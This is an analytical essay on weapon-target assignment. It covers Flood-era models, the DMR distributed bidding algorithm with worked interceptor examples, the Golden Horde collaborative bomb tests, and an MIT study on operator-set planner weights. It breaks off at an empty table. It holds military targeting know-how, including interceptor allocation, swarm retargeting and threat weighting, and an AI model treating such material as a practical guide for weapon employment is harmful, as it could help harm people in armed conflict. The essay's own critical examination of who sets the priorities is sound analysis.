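Weapon-target assignment divides a stock of weapons among a list of targets. Any weapon may miss, so several can be assigned to the same target, such as a second interceptor sent at an incoming missile in case the first one misses. CBBA cannot do this because it gives each task to one agent. The usual score function assigns a value to each target, and many versions also assign a cost to each weapon. These numbers largely determine which targets get several weapons and which get none.

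Merrill Flood suggested the model at a Princeton conference on linear programming in March 1957, according to a letter in *Operations Research*, *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*. It resembles matching workers to jobs, except that a second weapon on a target achieves less than the first. If each weapon has an even chance of destroying the target, the first removes half of the target's expected value and the second removes half of the remainder. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) showed that linear programming would still usually give a close approximation.

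A year later, denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), in *On Optimum Target Assignments*, described two versions of the problem. One counts the targets destroyed. The other gives each target its own value, and they supplied an algorithm for it. Their note is a standard reference for the *maximum marginal return* method, which assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it most increases the expected value destroyed. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, proved that the method finds the best assignment if all the weapons are identical and each extra weapon on a target adds less than the one before.

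Assigning a mixed stock of weapons is harder. In 1986, S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, like the problem of giving each drone a list of tasks. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), which describes software for an American missile shield, gives NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics. Hosein and Athans thought the difficulties ruled out "any hope of obtaining efficient optimal algorithms" for a closely related problem.

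But NP-completeness describes only the worst case. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours, and their method scales to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. A headquarters that holds all the data can therefore often find the best assignment for the numbers it has entered. It still has to choose those numbers, and a group of drones may have no headquarters that holds all the data.

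### Three interceptors and two missiles

Distributed Marginal Return (DMR) is an algorithm for groups without a central computer. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, present it as a generalisation of CBAA, the single-task version of CBBA. Two of the four authors, Glen Pearce and Helen Krause, work at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, which also funded the research. The agents try to solve this problem:

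minimise Σⱼ wⱼ Πₖ (1 − pₖⱼ)^xₖⱼ + Σₖ Σⱼ cₖ xₖⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xₖⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon k, and xₖⱼ = 0 or 1

Here wⱼ is the weight of target j, pₖⱼ is the chance that weapon k destroys it, xₖⱼ is 1 if weapon k goes to target j, and cₖ is the cost of using weapon k. The product is the chance that every weapon sent at the target fails to destroy it. The formula adds the expected surviving target weight and the cost of all the weapons used, and lower totals are better.

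Suppose a defender faces two incoming missiles, with weights of 10 and 4, and has three interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of success. If each interceptor costs 1, the defender does best by sending two at the 10-point missile and one at the 4-point missile. The expected surviving weight is 2.5 + 2, the interceptors cost 3, and the total is 7.5.

At a cost of 2.2 per interceptor, the best plan still sends two interceptors at the 10-point missile but leaves the 4-point missile alone, for a total of 10.9. Sending a third interceptor at the 4-point missile would raise the total to 11.1, because it adds 2.2 in cost and removes only 2 points of surviving weight. The 4-point missile therefore gets through even though the defender has a spare interceptor and no other use for it.

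| Cost per interceptor | Sent at the 10-point missile | Sent at the 4-point missile | Chance the 10-point missile gets through | Chance the 4-point missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Above 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The cost matters only relative to the weights. Doubling both weights while leaving the cost at 2.2 would make the defender engage both missiles again. Raising the estimated kill probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would also change the assignment, because the interceptor would then remove 2.4 points from the smaller missile's surviving weight, just enough to justify its cost. An engineer who revises a test result can therefore change which missile gets through without changing anything that looks like a priority.

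The product in the formula also assumes that weapons miss independently. If the interceptors share a radar track and that track is wrong, they all miss, and the 10-point missile gets through however many the defender sends. The formula would then overstate the value of the second interceptor.

### What an interceptor costs

The cost of an interceptor in the formula has to reflect its possible later uses as well as its purchase price, because DMR plans a single volley and its objective can represent later attacks only through that cost. Mammadov and colleagues leave changing situations to future work. If the defender has time to fire once, look, and fire again only after a miss, two interceptors still give a 75% chance of stopping a missile, but the defender uses an average of 1.5 instead of the two needed to fire both at once.

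The question of what to save became urgent during the 2026 war with Iran. PBS News reported in *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026) that a US defence official and a NATO official had described a "beyond critical" shortage of advanced interceptors in Europe. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli officials were conserving their Arrow interceptors and using David's Sling and even Iron Dome against threats neither system was originally designed to handle. In *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026), former Israeli general Eran Ortal explains how interception policy may change as American stocks shrink.

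Allies also have to settle whose interceptors to use. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the United States and Israel had agreed in advance on a framework under which high-end interceptors such as America's THAAD would take on most of the ballistic missiles aimed at Israel. This caused a "significant" drawdown of American stocks, while Israel could maintain its own high-end ones. An engineer could reproduce that policy in DMR by giving the American interceptors a lower cost. The algorithm would then tend to use them first, and anyone reading the list of costs would see only that some were lower than others.

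*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) uses the same objective but also describes alternatives. One makes the choice easier to see by solving the problem for a range of weapon budgets and comparing the results. In the interceptor example, the expected surviving weight is 14 with no interceptors, 9 with one, 6.5 with two and 4.5 with three. A commander could choose from that list without saying what an interceptor is worth in points.

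Norkin also allows a cap on each target's chance of survival, because some targets must be hit with near certainty. If the cap is 50% for each missile, the defender engages both, even at a cost of 2.2. If the cap is 25%, the defender needs four interceptors and has three, so the problem has no solution. The software then has to report that it cannot meet the requirement, which a commander would presumably want to know. DMR's objective always yields a best answer, even if that answer lets a missile through.

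Another option is to drop target values and maximise the chance of destroying every target. For the two missiles, this chance is 37.5% whether the spare interceptor goes to the 10-point missile or the 4-point one, so the choice between them then depends on a tie-breaking rule.

### Abandoning a base to save another

DMR assigns weights to the incoming missiles, while Hosein and Athans assign them to the places the missiles are aimed at, which can lead to a very different defence. They assume that a place survives only if every missile aimed at it is stopped or fails to destroy it, so stopping most of the missiles may not save it.

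In a simple example, two missiles are heading for each of two equally valuable bases, and the defender has four interceptors that each have a 0.5 chance of success. Any missile that gets through destroys its base. If the missiles are given equal weights, the best plan sends one interceptor at each. Each base then has a 25% chance of surviving, so on average half a base survives. If the weights are on the bases instead, the best plan sends two interceptors at each missile heading for one of the bases. That base has a 56% chance of surviving, and the other is certain to be lost.

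In what Hosein and Athans call a *preferential defence*, the defender must decide which assets to leave "completely undefended". This saves more on average, but the defender has to know where each missile will land. Without that information, they say, the best the defender can do is shoot down as many dangerous missiles as possible. Their examples of assets include military installations, harbours and population centres, all of which need values on a single scale.

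An engineer who chooses between these two objectives decides whether the software may accept the loss of a base. That decision arguably matters more than the choice of any single weight, and it would be hard to spot in a list of settings because it is part of the formula.

### Bidding when agents can share a target

CBAA can settle each task separately because each task goes to only one agent. In weapon-target assignment, the value of a bid depends on which other weapons are assigned to the same target. Suppose each of the three interceptors belongs to a different agent and costs 1. Each agent calculates that engaging the 10-point missile would lower the total by 4. But two interceptors together would lower it by 5.5 rather than 8, because the second one matters only if the first misses.

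One solution is to accept a single change at a time and let everybody recalculate, which takes many rounds of messages. DMR accepts several changes at once, as long as they don't affect each other:

1. Each agent lists every change to one of its own weapons that would lower the total. It might send the weapon at a target, move it to another target or withdraw it. The amount by which the total would fall is the bid's marginal return.
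2. The agents exchange these lists, relaying them where necessary, and wait until they have everyone's.
3. Each agent merges the lists and accepts the bid with the highest marginal return.
4. It deletes every other bid for the same weapon, and every bid that would add a weapon to, or take one from, a target affected by the accepted bid.
5. It accepts the highest remaining bid and repeats step 4 until the merged list is empty. A new round then begins.

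The process ends when no agent can find an improvement, or after a preset number of rounds. Because all the agents apply the same rules to the same merged list, they should reach the same assignment. They also need a common rule for breaking ties, which would be frequent with identical interceptors, but the published pseudocode does not include one.

Mammadov and colleagues prove that the marginal returns of bids accepted in one round add up exactly. The objective is a sum of one amount per target, and each amount depends only on the weapons assigned to that target. Moving one weapon therefore changes at most two amounts, and bids with no target in common do not affect each other's marginal returns.

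In the interceptor example, the total starts at 14. In the first round, the agents accept one bid on the 10-point missile, with a return of 4, and one on the 4-point missile, with a return of 1. The total falls to 9. The third agent's bids conflict with those two, so it joins the attack on the 10-point missile in the second round, and the total falls to 7.5. A user can stop the process early to reduce radio traffic, but stopping after one round would leave the third interceptor unused and raise the 10-point missile's chance of getting through from 25% to 50%.

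DMR can also miss the best assignment, because it stops when no change to a single weapon would improve the result, although changing two at once might. Suppose weapon A has a 0.9 chance of destroying target X and a 0.8 chance of destroying target Y, while weapon B has a 0.8 chance against X and cannot reach Y. Both targets have a weight of 10 and each weapon costs 1. DMR sends A to X. Adding B there or moving A to Y would lose more than it gained, so the bidding ends with Y untouched and a total of 12 in expected surviving target value and weapon costs. Sending A to Y and B to X would reduce that total to 6.

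### What the agents tell each other

Mammadov and colleagues say that the agents share only each target's identity and value, and keep their weapons' characteristics private. This would be useful in a coalition whose members don't want to reveal what their weapons can do. However, every bid also contains the weapon's cost and its kill probability against the target. The agents need at least the kill probability, because they can't calculate what a second interceptor would add without knowing how likely the first is to miss.

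According to the paper, agents also need not know how many others there are. But each must wait for a list from every agent before accepting any bids, and it is hard to see how it would know when it had them all. If an agent crashes or loses its radio and the others keep waiting for it, the round never finishes.

The extra information in the bids is probably an advantage for an operator. A log of the bids would show each agent's estimate of what its weapon could do and what it would cost, so someone could later reconstruct why no agent engaged a particular target. CBBA's bids are single numbers and contain much less information.

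### Tests against CBAA and GRAPE

The main simulation used 100 random problems with 1 to 30 targets, 1 to 15 agents and 1 to 10 weapons per agent. Mammadov and colleagues ran DMR and two older algorithms for up to six rounds of communication and compared the median totals. DMR was well ahead after the first round and stayed ahead. It also did best when they varied the numbers of targets, agents and weapons one at a time. In most scenarios, DMR reached a total in one round that the other methods only approached after three to six rounds.

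One of the other methods was CBAA, with each weapon treated as an agent. Its limit of one agent per task was a serious handicap, because with 150 weapons and 30 targets it leaves at least 120 weapons unused. At a cost of 1 in the interceptor example, it would send one interceptor at each missile and finish at 9 instead of 7.5. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge the disadvantage and say the comparison was meant to show its effect. The comparison shows that allowing several weapons per target helps, but it provides little evidence about whether DMR's way of doing so is good.

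The fairer comparison was with GRAPE, which lets agents form groups. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos designed it for large swarms of simple robots in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (2017). Each robot does one task, but a task may need several robots. Each agent has its own score for every combination of task and group size, and joins whichever group gives it the highest score. It tells the others when it moves but doesn't need their permission. The process ends in a *Nash stable* arrangement, in which no agent could raise its score by moving on its own.

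Jang and colleagues prove that this always happens if agents never prefer a larger group to a smaller one for the same task. The result is at least half as good as the best possible if adding an agent never lowers a group's combined score. They say that because nobody can supervise every robot in a large swarm, the human operator's only remaining role is to describe the mission at a high level.

The engineer must still turn that description into a score for each agent, and the scoring method can decide which missiles get through. Suppose agents that attack the same missile share the credit equally, and each interceptor costs 1. An agent attacking the 4-point missile alone scores 1, but it would score about 1.9 by joining two others against the 10-point missile. All three interceptors therefore go to the 10-point missile, and the 4-point missile gets through. If each agent instead scores only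 what it adds, with the same weights and costs, the third agent would score just 0.25 at the 10-point missile, so it attacks the 4-point missile.

Mammadov and colleagues report that GRAPE accepts changes from one agent per round. Six rounds may be too few for it to finish with 15 agents, so the comparison mainly shows that DMR is faster.

The number of rounds is also an incomplete measure of communication. Mammadov and colleagues want few rounds partly because an enemy can use radio emissions to find the agents. A DMR agent with 10 weapons and 30 targets may have to send up to 300 bids in the first round, and other agents may have to relay them. CBAA's messages are far shorter. A DMR group could therefore finish in fewer rounds and still spend longer transmitting, but the paper doesn't measure the amount of data sent.

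A separate test used 100 problems small enough for a computer to check every possible assignment, with 2 to 5 targets, 1 to 3 agents and 1 to 3 weapons each. After one or two rounds, DMR's median total was almost identical to the best possible. This is good evidence that DMR usually works well on problems of that size. It is weaker evidence about bad cases like the one with weapons A and B, because a median can be high even when some results are poor, and the spread of results wasn't reported.

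Mammadov and colleagues drew the weights and kill probabilities at random and scored every assignment with the same formula that DMR was designed to minimise. This is a reasonable way to test an optimiser, but it can't show whether the formula describes what a commander would want. The simulations also don't show what happens if an agent's kill probabilities are wrong, or if a sensible person would rank the targets differently.

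### Where the weights come from

DMR takes each target's weight, which represents its "strategic importance", as an input. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's student guide, the US joint targeting cycle establishes the end state and the commander's objectives before it prioritises targets. An air defence system that detected a missile twenty seconds ago has no time for this process, so it needs a formula to prioritise targets.

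*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) reviews ground-based air defence systems in which one part estimates how dangerous each aircraft is and another uses those estimates to assign weapons. Researchers had documented weapon assignment well, but Roux and van Vuuren call threat evaluation a "poorly defined process" because it tries to reproduce an operator's thinking in real time. Developers also usually keep the inner workings of these systems secret.

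Threat evaluation usually considers capability and intent. Capability is fairly straightforward to assess from factors such as an aircraft's weapons and its distance from the place it might attack. Judging intent is often very subjective, and the system may infer it from the aircraft's speed, heading, altitude, evasive manoeuvres or use of fire-control radar. A target weight of 10 may therefore include a guess about what a pilot means to do, but in the assignment software it looks as exact as any other number.

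On land, these systems generally advise an operator working under severe stress. On ships, where the main danger is often a missile heading for the ship itself, they often run fully automatically. A commander can set the priorities of the defended places beforehand, but the developer usually writes the formula that turns a radar track into a threat value. That formula meets the test for an embedded decision unless the commander has at least seen it.

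A recent alternative is to have a language model weigh all the factors. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini assign ten interceptors to ten incoming targets in a simulation with three defended sites. They stress that it did so "without any predefined weights". Its assignments stopped every target, though the conventional algorithms did about equally well.

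The prompt still gave the model a threat level for each target and a priority for each site, such as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It also told the model to prefer short distances and avoid frequent reassignments. The researchers removed the numbers that weighted these considerations against each other, which they regarded as brittle and dependent on the scenario. The model still had to make those trade-offs, but a commander could no longer look them up. The model also could not hold back an interceptor, because the prompt required each one to have a target.

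The model can generate reasons for its assignments, but they may not be reliable. In the paper's illustration of a possible response, two interceptors have new targets according to the explanation, but the assignment is identical to the previous one. This may just be a mistake in the mock-up, but an operator who read only the explanation would misunderstand what the interceptors were about to do.

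### What the objective leaves out

DMR's objective contains only target weights, kill probabilities and weapon costs. It has no term for civilian harm, doubt about what a target is, or the political consequences of hitting it.

The probabilities in the formula describe whether a weapon will destroy the target, not whether the target has been identified correctly. The air defence systems in Roux and van Vuuren's review evaluate aircraft of unknown identity as well as hostile ones. Suppose a radar track has a 40% chance of being a bomber with a weight of 10, and is otherwise an airliner. An engineer might multiply the two and enter a weight of 4. The formula has no penalty for shooting down an airliner, so the software would treat the track exactly like the 4-point missile. At a cost of 1, it would fire a spare interceptor at something that is probably an airliner.

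Political meaning is harder to express as a number. Destroying a radar near a border might widen a war, and the danger might depend on what else the attacker hits that day. DMR values each target separately and adds up the values, so it can't represent a strike that is acceptable alone but not in combination with another. Its proof that returns add up depends on this separation.

Mammadov and colleagues argue in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage" through better allocation and precision, and help prevent accidental escalation. The model offers some support for a weaker claim. If the weights reflect how many people each incoming missile threatens, a better assignment will protect more people. The cost term also discourages firing weapons that would add little, which reduces the number that could hit the wrong building.

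However, two targets with the same weight, kill probabilities and weapon costs get the same score even if one is in a desert and the other is next to a hospital. A better assignment can also use more weapons. At a cost of 1 in the interceptor example, DMR fires three interceptors and CBAA fires two. The simulations did not measure collateral damage, so the claim about it remains an assumption.

A weapon's cost in DMR is the same for every target, but an engineer could make it vary by target and include the expected harm to people nearby. The objective would still be a sum of separate amounts for each target, so the proof would still hold unless strikes on neighbouring targets endangered the same people. But someone would have to decide how many points a civilian death counts for, and a high enough target weight could outweigh those points, as it could with a no-strike list written as a penalty.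 A cap on the expected harm at each target, like Norkin's cap on survival, would prevent this. The engineer would still need a figure for the cap, but a commander could understand that figure without knowing how the target weights worked.

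## The US Air Force's Golden Horde bombs, 2020 to 2021

Golden Horde was a US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) programme to build bombs that share information after release and choose among targets together. The published tests of DMR are simulations, but AFRL tested Golden Horde by dropping real weapons on a test range. In three flight tests between December 2020 and May 2021, F-16 fighters released two, then four, then six modified bombs. AFRL announced the result of each test.

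The Air Force made Golden Horde one of its high-priority "Vanguard" projects in 2019. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, the project grew out of work on a cheap cruise missile, after the Air Force's acquisition chief told the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to move faster. To save time, the engineers replaced the seeker in an existing weapon, the laser-guided Small Diameter Bomb, with a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers, a radio link to the other bombs, and a processor to run the algorithms. AFRL used this version only as a testbed and did not plan to field it.

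### Plays and rules

AFRL calls the method "play calling", after American football. A *play* is a set behaviour for the group that switches on or off under predefined conditions, and a *playbook* is a collection of plays. Asia Times, relaying a report by Defense News, says the playbook covers events such as sighting a new threat or losing some of the bombs. In its example, four bombs are flying towards a target when one detects something more important. Two divert to it and the other two carry on.

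The bombs also carry what AFRL calls rules of engagement, a term armed forces normally use for orders about when and how their members may use force. In Golden Horde, the rules are constraints that a mission planner loads before the flight. In the first test, the bombs used them to determine whether one target had higher priority than another. The rules therefore include something like a commander's target list as well as limits on what the bombs may attack.

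AFRL's releases describe the outcome of the bombs' choices but not the algorithm. It is unclear whether the ranking was a simple order or a set of numerical weights, or whether the bombs divided up the targets by anything like an auction.

### The three flight tests

| Date | Bombs | New information in flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2, from one F-16 | A GPS jammer | The bombs agreed on two other targets but hit a fail-safe location |
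| 19 February 2021 | 4, from one F-16 | A pop-up target | The bombs divided several targets among themselves and hit them at coordinated times |
| 25 May 2021 | 6, from two F-16s | A new high-priority target, sent from the ground | The bombs hit every planned target |

*Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021) describes the first test, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The two bombs established communication with each other and detected a jammer. Their software determined from preloaded rules that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and the bombs jointly selected the two targets that ranked highest. However, because of what AFRL called an "improper weapon software load", the guidance commands never reached the navigation system, so both bombs flew to the fail-safe location.

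AFRL's principal investigator, Steven Stockbridge, was "very pleased" with the results, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bombs had failed to hit the right target. Both descriptions are fair, because the allocation worked but the guidance failed. Someone who could see only the messages between the bombs would have thought they were about to hit the two most important targets, but neither bomb carried out the plan. Agreement doesn't guarantee success with CBBA either, because its drones can agree on a plan that rests on wrong information.

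The two bombs had at least three candidate targets, so they could not hit them all, and under their rules they did not attack the jammer. A working GPS jammer can interfere with other weapons, so a commander with more aircraft on the way might have wanted to hit it first. The rules could cover that situation only if the planner had thought of it.

The bombs' seeker was built to detect GPS jammers, so the locations of the other two targets were presumably already in memory. If so, the bombs were comparing a target they had just detected with entries on a list, and could not check whether those entries were still correct.

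Before the second test, the team fixed the software and checked it in simulations that included the real hardware. AFRL reported that in the test, the four bombs identified a pop-up target (one that appears during the mission), assigned themselves to several targets and hit them at coordinated times. This was the fullest test of the bombs' ability to divide up targets by themselves, but AFRL did not explain how the pop-up target changed the assignment.

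In the third test, a ground station messaged the bombs to engage a new high-priority target. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* calls this the programme's first in-flight target update. Two of the bombs also struck a single location at the same time, and two others made a coordinated attack on separate targets. Plain CBBA could not have assigned two bombs to one target, but AFRL (2021) said the timing algorithm handled the double strike without any software changes.

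The change of priority in this test came from the ground. The bombs may still have selected which of them would take the new target, but they did not have to determine its priority.

### Who decided what

Three decisions determined where the bombs in the first test were supposed to go and where they went. The first was the ranking, which a mission planner loaded before the flight. AFRL's releases don't mention a commander approving it, and a test on a range may not have needed that approval. In a real operation, the ranking would not be an embedded command decision if the commander had seen it or expressly delegated it to the planner.

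But the planner may not have chosen every individual object. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* says that a human operator selects either targets or "specific target groups" in advance. If a group can be a type of target, such as GPS jammers, the planner has chosen a description rather than particular objects, and the software decides what fits it. The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* suggested that the technology could eventually let aircraft launch weapons into a general area without identifying specific targets first.

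After release, the software made the second decision, which was how to apply the ranking to what the bombs found, with no person involved. It had to recognise the signal as a jammer, compare it with the other targets, and choose two targets. The Georgia Tech Research Institute supplied the algorithms, so its engineers had decided much of how this would work before the planner loaded any rules.

The plays probably contain command decisions. Colonel Garry Haase, who directed AFRL's munitions work, described a play to AFCEA in which two weapons leave the group to deal with a new target while the rest continue. In a group of four, that takes half the force away from the original target. A commander might have sent one weapon, or all four. Either whoever wrote the play set the number, or the software calculated it from something else an engineer had set.

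Three months before the first test, the Air Force was still working out how to write playbooks, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Brigadier General Heath Collins, who oversaw weapons buying for the service, said the Air Force needed to learn more about how the approach would apply to particular weapons and targets.

The third decision was the choice of fail-safe location. Someone must have made it before release, because the bombs received no other location in flight, but AFRL has not said who. According to the fact sheet, the rules of engagement specify what should happen if the bombs find no acceptable option, which suggests that the planner normally decides. In December, though, the bombs had found two acceptable options, and the fault was inside the weapons, between the processor that chose the targets and the system that steered.

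A drone that loses its instructions may be able to circle or fly home, but a falling bomb has to land somewhere within minutes, so choosing its fail-safe location is in effect choosing a target. On a test range, the location can be empty ground. In a war, the planner might choose the original target, which may no longer be worth hitting, or open ground, which someone has to be sure will still be empty. The fail-safe probably got less attention than the ranking, yet in December it was the only one of the three decisions that affected where the bombs landed.

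### Staying within the rules

AFRL calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they engage only targets or groups that a person has preselected and use only plays that a person has approved. In a statement that Asia Times quotes, the Air Force says Golden Horde "only selects from set plays and cannot violate defined Rules of Engagement". Haase distinguished the bombs from weapons that use artificial intelligence to make independent decisions, and said that people often asked about this because of the *Terminator* films.

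These limits are worth having. If no play or rule allows an attack on a convoy, the software should not start one, however valuable the convoy is. Even in the December failure, the bombs went to a fail-safe location that someone had picked in advance.

But the bombs still have to choose among the options that the limits define. Haase described a weapon in flight determining whether a threat is "a higher priority target now than what I was going after before". The bomb can use a list written before the flight to decide this only if the list's author foresaw the comparison and the bomb has correctly identified what it found.

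Suppose the rules rank targets of type A above those of type B, and four bombs are on their way to a B. One of them picks up a signal that has a 60% chance of coming from an A. Two bombs divert if the play requires 50% confidence, but all four carry on if it requires 70%. The confidence level therefore determines what the bombs attack, even though neither choice breaks the rules, since the ranking and the list of approved targets are the same in both cases.

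DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic "Golden Horde" on Adversaries* (2019) gives the example of three missiles aimed at one target. If the first destroys it, the other two can switch to targets on a list of alternatives. But something must first establish that the original target is destroyed. If that assessment is wrong, the missiles can follow the list correctly and still leave the most important target standing.

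In these cases the software arguably isn't judging anything, since it only applies conditions that people wrote. Whoever set the confidence level made the judgement earlier, without seeing the situation. A pilot with the same list might notice that the signal was coming from a civilian airport and hold off, but a bomb that can sense only jammers can't do that unless its rules already include the airport.

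AFRL expected the weapons to encounter situations that its playbook writers had not foreseen. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Weapons Swarming Software in October*, an official described a planned demonstration in which a software version of the weapon would face unexpected problems on a swarm mission. AFRL would then use the data to find where the playbooks needed to change. This is a sensible way to improve a playbook, but the changes come too late for the mission that exposed the problem.

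Another defence is that vetting targets before the mission matters more than what the bombs do afterwards. Popular Mechanics, cited by Asia Times, argues that Golden Horde is no more dangerous to civilians than other weapons, and that the larger issue is making sure that targets which needlessly endanger civilians aren't approved. Vetting would remove the worst options, but it is harder when nobody knows which of the approved strikes will take place. With ten approved targets and six bombs, one to a target, the group could strike 210 combinations of targets, and a commander who approved each target separately may not accept all of them.

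The in-flight update in the third test is a partial solution because it lets someone outside the group change the priorities after launch, but it requires a working radio link. Sprague (2021), in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*, says the programme was looking at weapons for large contested areas "even with severely degraded connectivity", where the bombs' independence is most useful but an operator is least likely to get a message through.

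Relying more on operators would also give up some of the expected benefit. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argued in Defense.info's *Air Force Research Lab’s Golden Horde Swarming Weapons* that collaborative bombs would let the military fire smaller salvos than it does with weapons that human operators have to target and retarget individually. Much of that reduction would come from letting software do the retargeting.

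### From bombs to a simulated Colosseum

The Air Force had also planned to test a collaborative decoy, and then to fly decoys and bombs together, but it had cancelled both plans by the time the second bomb test was announced. In June 2021, a few days after the last test, General Arnold Bunch said that the Air Force did not expect to move the technology immediately into a "program of record", meaning a formally funded acquisition programme. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the Air Force would use the results in simulations and experiments instead.

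AFRL turned to a simulation environment called the Colosseum, where companies could test their own software for collaborative weapons. The first competition, Operation Protovision, had eight entrants: six companies, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and a team from AFRL. Sprague reported plans to hold a round every quarter and have the winners fly their software on drones in 2022.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and scheduled the first round for 8 and 9 December 2021. The entrants' software controlled cruise missiles attacking a regional air defence system with radars, jammers and long- and short-range missiles. The main aim of this "preseason" round was to get every entry working. The organisers do not appear to have published the winners or results of any round.

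The competition also moved away from the playbook approach. Johns Hopkins APL (2021) said that the organisers had identified "dynamic target assignment" as an ideal candidate for machine learning and had designed the scenario to test it. A planner can read a written rule that ranks one target above another. If a model learned to assign targets by trial and error in a simulator, there might be no such rule to read, and the model's priorities would depend partly on how the engineers scored its practice runs.

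By November 2022, Golden Horde was "coming to closure", according to a senior Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force planned to pass its lessons to the Colosseum and to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilots would direct these aircraft, which would then carry out their tasks autonomously. No later official account of Golden Horde's status seems to be public, but work on similar weapons has continued elsewhere. In 2026, a US Black Hawk helicopter launched a group of Altius-700 drones that detected targets autonomously and exchanged data with one another, according to Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026).

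## An MIT experiment in letting operators reset the weights, 2012

In the systems described so far, somebody usually sets the priorities before the mission and the software applies them. Clare, Cummings and colleagues at MIT tested whether it helps to let the operator change them while the vehicles are working. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), they compared a planner with fixed weights to two versions with weights that the operator could reset. The team included Jonathan How, one of the inventors of CBBA, and Andrew Whitten, who had extended CBBA to tasks that depend on one another.

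Complaints about a planner with fixed weights prompted the study. Clare (2010) reports in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a thesis on the same experiment, that the planner had frustrated about 35% of the participants in an earlier test. One of them wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". An operator can reject such a planner's proposal, but the planner will still rank the alternatives by the weights its designers chose.

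### Four vehicles and one operator

The test bed, OPS-USERS, simulated a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. They searched an area of land and water for tanks and boats, tracked what they found, and destroyed hostile targets when the rules allowed. Each vehicle ran CBBA and bid against the others for tasks. A ground station predicted how they would bid and proposed plans to the operator.

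Only operators could identify each target as hostile, friendly or unknown and give it a high, medium or low priority, and they had to approve every weapon launch. They could also create search tasks for particular areas and accept, reject or modify a proposed plan, but they could never assign a task to a particular vehicle. To modify a plan, an operator dragged an unassigned task into it, and the software looked for an assignment that included the task. Sometimes there were too few vehicles to do every task.

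A button flashed whenever the software found a plan that scored at least 5% better than the current one. Operators could open the planning screen at any time, but this threshold affected when they were likely to look. The software scored plans using the current weights, so if those weights reflected the wrong priorities, the button would flash for the wrong plans.

### What the operators could change

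The fixed-weight planner maximised the number of assigned tasks, weighted by priority, while minimising the time lost switching between them. The other two versions let the operator choose from five goals, one at a time in one interface and in any combination in the other.

| Goal | What it rewarded | Weight if selected | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | Exploring unsearched areas | 1.0 | 0.05 |
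| Search and loiter tasks | Doing the tasks that the operator had created | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Target tracking | Following known targets | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Destroying hostiles | Assigning strikes on tracked hostile targets | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fuel efficiency | Travelling more slowly and refuelling less often | 1.0 | 0.05 |

In CBBA, an agent with room in its bundle can take any task that adds to its score, so at a weight of 0.05 an armed drone with no higher-scoring task might have planned a strike for very few points. At a weight of zero, a strike adds nothing to the score, so the researchers chose zero to stop the planner from assigning strikes without the operator's permission. But a zero weight prevents strikes only until somebody selects the goal, unlike a constraint that forbids them whatever the weights are.

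The researchers allowed only "on" or "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. After pilot tests, they set the weight at 1.0 for a selected goal and 0.05 for most unselected ones, aiming for behaviour that seemed intuitive to operators. Operators could not change this twenty-to-one ratio.

The combination interface also gave every selected goal the same weight, so an operator could not rank them. Equal weights may not make the goals equally important. Suppose there are two known targets, and the operator has created ten search tasks and selected both tracking and searching as goals. If the planner scores each goal by the share of its tasks that a plan includes, tracking one more target adds 0.5 and doing one more search adds 0.1, so one target counts as much as five searches.

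Three of the 20 people who could adjust the weights noticed that the planner seemed to favour some goals over others, although the researchers had told them that all selected goals counted the same. Clare suggests that imperfect automation or design might explain this, but the way the goals were measured could also have caused it.

Some of the labels also had side effects. Selecting area coverage made the vehicles ignore the operator's search tasks and stop actively tracking the targets they had found. An operator might want to search more widely without either effect.

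### Orders that changed every five minutes

The 30 participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 21, and only one had served in the military. Each person used only one interface, with ten people per interface. After training, they carried out two 20-minute missions in random order. Each mission had ten hidden, moving targets, and a simulated command centre sent instructions and intelligence by chat.

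In the standard mission, the rules of engagement told operators to track every target they found and destroy all hostile ones. In the other mission, the rules changed every five minutes:

| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
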